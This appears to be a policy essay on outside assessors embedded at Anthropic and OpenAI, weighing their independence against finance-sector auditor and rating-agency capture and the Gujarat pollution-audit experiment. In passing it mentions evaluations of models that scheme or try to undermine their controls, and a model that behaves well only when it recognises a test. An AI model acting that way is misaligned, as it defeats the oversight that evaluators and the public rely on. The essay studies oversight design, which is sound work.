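Readers can also see which conclusions are closer to guesses. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, that estimate leaves 20% of the increase to other causes, which alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one.

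Readers have only METR's account of the interviews and much of the internal data. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

Public benchmark results over the next year will offer another check. If Anthropic is improving its models at double the old rate, outsiders should see some of that, although they won't be able to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from AI.

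METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible as arithmetic, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

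On the same day, METR published a more important disagreement with Anthropic, about whether its models had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy meant to give early warning that they may be able to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR showed independence by publishing this, but did so nearly four months after the date its assessment covered.

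### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job, and OpenAI gives them much narrower access than Anthropic gives METR.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of OpenAI's training methods against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. That experience is useful, but Apollo may also have to judge methods it helped to test.

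Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could misuse such a right to keep out a known critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

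Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least like an auditor. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and points to a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying the firm makes their relationship unusual.

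The table compares the terms on publication, including those of METR's work at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Which redactions METR thought highly relevant |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR, October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
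| METR's assessment at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, as EconoTimes reports | Require redactions in set categories, and decide what belongs in them | Whether METR thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information; refuse to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
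| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions; bar results about models used only inside the company | What access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

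OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to complain about their own manager would have good reason to keep quiet, so Apollo may not hear the complaint at all.

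Transluce's publishing restriction bears most directly on autonomy. Its team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but will publish results only about released models. Developers usually first let a new model work alone inside the company, before release, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about how such an internal model behaves. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

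Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees can point out what assessors have missed. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

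Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, the partners are credible and the investigations are valuable, but objects to calling it enough. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of September. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from that promise, and hopes the pilot will still lead to it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the terms of that agreement will show whether the pilot has led towards what Altman promised.

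### Gyges's case against METR

The harshest criticism concerns METR's role at Anthropic, where its access is deepest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges wrote it on 16 September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, but most of the argument is about METR itself.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, METR would probably have to withdraw.

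METR's policy is to refuse money from AI companies for its assessments but to accept free use of their models for research. Gyges objects that this use is worth millions of dollars and is the main thing the companies sell.

Gyges also links some of METR's funding to Anthropic. A programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave METR $10 million, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had financed that programme. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

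METR is also small. It has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. This objection has some force, since the November assessment took half a year of labour and a team of METR's size can investigate one question well but can't monitor a whole company.

Anthropic gets less leverage over METR from providing free model use than from controlling access to its internal models. In November METR used the free models mostly for data analysis, and a researcher gains little personally from a free analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR could replace the free computing with a larger budget, but no donor can buy it access to Anthropic's internal models. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could no longer do some of its most important work.

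The ties deserve serious attention even if everyone involved is honest, because people often judge their friends more kindly without noticing. The May and November reviews show that METR's ties do not stop it from publishing serious disagreements with Anthropic, but they can't show whether a reviewer with no ties would have been harsher. METR's account of its pilot is direct evidence that relationships affected some decisions. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR for conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would cost little given how much depends on METR's credibility.

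Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity, partly answers these doubts. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge whether they are competent and whether they have been too friendly. METR published an appendix on its methods for the Hugging Face report, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote it. Personal ties would then matter less, because readers would have less need to rely on METR's judgement. But the company controls much of the evidence, and six weeks later Anthropic's redactions made the November assessment much harder for readers to judge.

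Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges points out that those examiners work for the government and that a bank cannot opt out of them. Anthropic says it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding could remove some objections about money, and a legal right of access would remove the more serious objection that the company can opt out.

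### Can any of these assessors block more autonomy?

None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a company from giving an AI system more autonomy. For decisions about autonomy, this may be the most important objection, because even a fully independent METR could only report that a model was not ready, and Anthropic would still decide what the model did next. Gyges lists the objection last and thinks it is perhaps the least important.

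OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to giving an outside assessor a way to stop a company from using a model. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to its Safety and Security Committee, which will also read Transluce's full findings. Under OpenAI's own framework, the board can reverse management's decisions. An assessor with alarming results could therefore try to persuade people who have the power to act, but it could not make them act. The formal dispute process covers the conditions of the assessment, not whether OpenAI should use a model.

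Publication can still put pressure on a company. NPR reports that METR's November findings raised concern about how close developers are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and led to calls for new regulation. This pressure depends on the assessor being free to publish, and it usually comes after the company has made its decision. METR's doubts about the July models could inform how Anthropic treats later models, but they came too late to affect what the July models did inside the company that summer.

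The insurer could give an assessor more power than any of these companies has given one. It could sign a contract that bars it from raising the claims agent's limit to $1,000 without the assessor's written agreement, and have the payment system enforce that veto. But the insurer would still choose and pay the assessor, and managers who wanted approval could look for a firm known for giving it.

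## What has happened to paid auditors and rating agencies in finance?

In finance, companies have long chosen and paid their own assessors, even though investors rely on the assessors' judgements. A company that sells shares to the public must hire an outside auditor, an accounting firm that checks its accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. A company that borrows by selling bonds usually hires a credit rating agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P), to grade how likely it is to repay.

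### How capture works

A client can capture its auditor or rating agency without bribing it, and often without asking for a favorable result. Suppose the insurer wants an outside firm to certify that its claims agent is ready to pay small claims on its own.

The insurer starts by choosing the firm. It can ask several how they would treat a borderline case, so it benefits even from honest disagreement among them. If three firms each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unfit agent, an insurer that can try all three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding one that passes it.

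The insurer can also replace the firm. The first year's work is expensive because the firm has to learn the insurer's systems, and much of its profit comes from later years. A firm that refuses the certificate risks losing that later profit.

Then the insurer buys something else from the same firm, such as help writing the agent's instructions. The firm now has more income to lose, and next year it will be checking an agent it helped build.

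Auditors are rewarded for leniency without anyone having to say so. An audit partner who settles borderline questions in the client's favour keeps the client and sells it extra work, and younger colleagues notice who gets promoted. Each concession is small and defensible, but it becomes the starting point for the following year, because an auditor who accepted thin evidence last time would have to admit a mistake to reject it now. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has compromised them.

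Concern for its reputation can discourage an assessor from approving doubtful work. In an invented example, an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. If the firm refuses to approve some doubtful accounts, there is a 30% chance that the client leaves, so the expected loss is $3 million. If it approves them, there is a 5% chance that they are badly wrong and, if they are, a 20% chance that anyone finds out. Discovery would cost the firm $200 million in lost business, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $2 million.

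| Situation | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from approving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells only the audit | $3 million | $2 million | Approve |
| It also earns $1 million a year from consulting for the client | $6 million | $2 million | Approve |
| It sells only the audit, and inspections double the chance of discovery | $3 million | $4 million | Refuse |
| The same, for a partner who bears 10% of the lost profit and 1% of the damage to the firm | $300,000 | $40,000 | Approve |

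Auditors lose less by refusing to approve a client's accounts if they are banned from selling that client consulting, and inspections increase what they lose by approving bad accounts. These measures may not be enough if the partner who makes the decision depends on one client while the whole firm shares the damage from a bad approval.

### Experiments on auditors' judgement

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a conflict of interest changes what people believe. The study gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases in which the rules did not dictate an answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

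The difference is modest, but these auditors had reasons to be strict. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They were also not asked to justify their answers to a client.

Two further experiments each used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. A buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. The advisers also gave a valuation that their clients would never see, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the experiment that varied the advisers' pay, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'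 valuation.

These private valuations did not differ significantly between advisers who received a fixed fee, a share of the outcome or a chance of future business. This is weak evidence that pay does not matter, because only about 19 advisers worked under each scheme. The evidence that taking a side biases people is stronger, because the bias appeared even among advisers who gained nothing from their client's success. METR's refusal of fees from AI companies may therefore protect its judgement less than it seems to.

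In another experiment, reported in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, self-serving bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to a group that socially pressured them to conform to its goals. An evaluator's colleagues could have the same effect if they care more about accurate findings than about the client.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about fees that might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert at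 Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from its work on the company.

Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Concern for reputation may restrain a firm on average but still fail to restrain the office that handles its most lucrative client.

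Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian banks probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An assessor that accepts a company's evidence without checking it at the source can miss a fraud even if it is independent and earns no consulting fees from the company.

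Wirecard also paid for the investigation that helped expose it. Its supervisory board hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to look into press allegations, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's business in Asia. KPMG had a specific question to answer and no past approvals to defend.

### Evidence that reputation disciplines auditors

Scandals are poor evidence of how auditors usually behave. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether fees were linked to going-concern opinions, which are public warnings that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so auditors influenced by fees would be expected to issue fewer. The study found no significant link between the warnings and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. DeFond and colleagues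 suggest that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the benefits of leniency for auditors.

*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* likewise found no link between non-audit fees and warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble. Those paying higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fees simply bought favorable opinions.

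By contrast, researchers at MIT, Michigan State and Stanford concluded that auditors were more likely to condone earnings management when clients paid them large fees for other services (*The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, MIT Sloan Management Review). Earnings management is the use of accounting choices to make profits look better.

Both findings could be right. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor gave no warning, everyone can see the omission, whereas an overly optimistic estimate of next year's unpaid bills may never attract attention. Reputation should be a stronger check where mistakes become public quickly, though this is an inference from the two results that neither group of researchers tested. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also cautions that the studies that found no effect may have used measures too crude to detect one.

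### What changed when borrowers began to pay for ratings

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. That became harder around 1970, when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and S&P followed in 1974.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change.

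The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, worth roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year, to the borrower in 1974. It occurred only where the agency had more to gain, such as on bonds that probably carried higher fees, or where the issuer had a stronger desire for a better rating.

The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. Bonsall attributes this to the contract with the issuer, which improves the flow of private information to the agency. METR accepted a similar trade-off of closer ties for better information when it moved a team into Anthropic's offices.

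### AAA ratings for collateralised debt

The 1970s evidence concerns ordinary company bonds, which investors could check against published accounts. Ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were much less accurate. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so much of the pool can default before they lose anything. An agency gave that tranche its highest grade, AAA, if the tranches below were large enough to protect it.

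Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each of 916 CDOs that one leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model would have allowed. The agency often rated a larger share AAA than its model allowed, and it made the largest upward adjustments to the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model.

In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), the agency's adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share of CDOs under the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, adjustments raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest share, 85.3% was AAA and the agency added almost nothing.

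The experience of the CDO's manager and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This suggests that analysts were not correcting for something the model left out. The agency had also relaxed its standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. Taking both problems into account, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades below AAA.

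The draft also describes how banks could influence the ratings. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before applying. The bank and the agency could then negotiate over the assumptions. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

Some evidence suggests that banks shopped for ratings in this way. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a study of CDOs backed by other securities, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. That pattern would arise if banks had dropped the agencies that offered lower ratings.

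Direct evidence of deliberate wrongdoing is scarcer. According to the 2009 draft, American regulators reviewed more than two million of the rating agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. This does little to clear the agencies, because capture can happen without anyone putting a request in writing or noticing the bias.

### Competition among rating agencies

More competition might make rating agencies more careful, since a careless agency could lose business to a careful one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of company bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The paper compared industries to see how Moody's and S&P responded.

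Where Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative about the price of bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation. In the illustration above, this would reduce the $200 million that the audit firm stood to lose.

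The result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) corrected differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurers' ratings in which the arrival of a second agency improved the information. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of national governments rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

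The safest conclusion is that competition does not reliably make ratings stricter when the customer wants a favourable answer. AI developers can choose from more outside evaluators than they could a few years ago, but that alone does not guarantee stricter assessments.

### Changing who pays, and limiting the relationship

Going back to payment by investors would introduce different biases, because an investor who already owns a bond loses money if its rating falls. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports experimental evidence that the client's position can bias ratings under this model too, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the effect. There is no clean test in finance of taking both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the audited party. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

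After Enron, the United States still had companies pay for their own audits but restricted their relationship with auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It makes a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also requires the lead audit partner to hand over to a colleague after five years.

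The ban on consulting is hard to evaluate because Congress changed so much else at the same time. If DeFond and colleagues are right, the ban removed a temptation that auditors already resisted to protect their reputations, at least when deciding whether to issue going-concern warnings. The ban still seems worth having for judgements that outsiders rarely see, where the evidence on earnings management is more worrying.

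Rotating audit partners has better support. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. They found that corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to fix errors, and the new partner has no earlier approvals to defend.

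Long relationships also seem to risk inflating credit ratings. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for those companies' bonds.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but may not help much. According to Martin's summary, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors cannot judge how much to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosure could even make the auditor more biased. The same doubt applies to METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties to AI companies.

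### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes–Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, sets standards and can punish violations. It inspects the largest firms every year by reviewing the files from some of their audits. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so audit firms cannot replace inspectors they dislike.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect them with those in countries that refused. Auditors whom the board could inspect issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups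 of countries.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tracked how audit firms' work on internal controls changed over time. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained misstatements. This suggests that the firm detected problems better and was not just more cautious. Audit fees also rose, so companies paid for at least part of the improvement.

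Inspectors are open to influence too. In 2015, after poor inspection results, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Over the next two years, people inside the PCAOB, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked more lists. KPMG staff used the lists to review and improve the files on those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017 and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB.

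A firm that knows which files an inspector will open can improve those and neglect the rest, just as an AI model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The KPMG case also shows that inspectors' independence can depend on where they hope to work next.

The board's own position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. In June 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined an overhaul of the inspection programme, according to Cohn's (2026) *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. By August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It has also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their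 quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Other changes point towards continued enforcement. In November the board created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It also approved a strategy running to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025.

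Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that the six largest firms had better results in their latest inspection reports. The headline results don't show whether the firms are auditing more carefully or the inspectors are choosing easier files or judging them less strictly.

### Which conditions apply to AI assessors?

The table compares American auditors with the outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI.

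| Condition | Auditors of public companies | Assessors of AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A committee of the company's board | The developer |
| Payment | A fee from the company | METR and Transluce take no fee for their assessments |
| Other work for the same company | The law bans many kinds | Each assessor and developer sets its own limits |
| Whether the company can do without them | No, the law requires an audit | Yes, the arrangements are voluntary |
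| What happens if the company drops them | It must announce this and disclose certain disagreements | Companies in METR's pilot could leave silently |
| What they check against | Detailed accounting rules | Few settled methods |
| Who inspects their work | The PCAOB | No equivalent body |

METR takes no fees, which removes the most familiar source of capture. But it still depends on developers for access, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Andersen, by contrast, could have lost Enron and kept more than 99% of its revenue.

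Concern for reputation may also restrain AI assessors less than it restrains auditors and rating agencies. A bankruptcy or default eventually exposes a bad audit or rating, but a model's hidden faults may cause no visible harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces back to the assessment.

The insurer could still adopt some of the protections used in finance. Its board could hire the assessor for a fixed three-year term, buy nothing else from it, and agree to tell the insurance regulator if the board ended the contract early. A second firm could recheck a few of the assessor's files each year, without telling anyone beforehand which ones.

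## What has happened when manufacturers chose their own inspectors?

Economists have tested what happens when somebody rechecks an assessor's work, as the insurer could arrange. They did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists changed several parts of that arrangement at once for a randomly chosen group of factories. Because the choice was random, their results are more reliable than those of most studies of auditors.

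### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water. The original rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. A factory that broke the pollution limits risked closure.

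The audits were nearly worthless. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and only skimmed them.

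The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
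3. Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a back-check on each visit is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a back-check on at least one of them.

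Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found that 19% were.

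Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of factories just under the particle limit, when the true share was 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that most of the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

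Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives this as a 28% reduction. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

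Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's pattern of enforcement explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. This is discouraging for the outside assessors at AI companies, who can't make anyone act on their findings.

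### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors get a higher fee and nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money. If somebody checks their work but the factory still chooses the auditor, auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking readings.

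The data contain weaker evidence on two of the changes. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently experienced a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old system, apparently because they realised somebody might check those too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the differences.

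The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

A parallel trial tested a more obvious remedy, roughly doubling government inspections from two to four per factory a year. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the research, reported that, in early results, those factories received more citations for violations. But in their full analysis, published in 2018, the economists found that the extra visits had improved compliance only slightly. The regulator had already been choosing to visit many of the worst offenders, so inspectors found few new ones when they made additional visits to randomly chosen factories.

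In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can choose a friendly one. The factory pays a fixed price.

### Garages that test their customers' cars

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage will test their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that ought to fail. A garage has much more to gain from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test fee, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year.

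Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and fleet depots between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so with one more rival nearby, a garage would pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

Garages in busy areas might be better at repairs or have customers with cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and looked for patterns that honest testing would not produce. Depots that test only their own fleets, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition had a clear effect on cars built before 2001 but almost none on newer ones. This pattern points to cheating, because the rules made it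 easier to get an older car through by erasing its stored fault codes.

The garages remained lenient even though the state was already checking them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and revoked 66 licences. Habte and Holm, in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found the same relationship in 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. Neither study was an experiment, but together they make it hard to believe that customers who want a pass will reward the strictest inspector. Becker and Milbourn found a similar pattern in credit ratings, though other researchers dispute their results.

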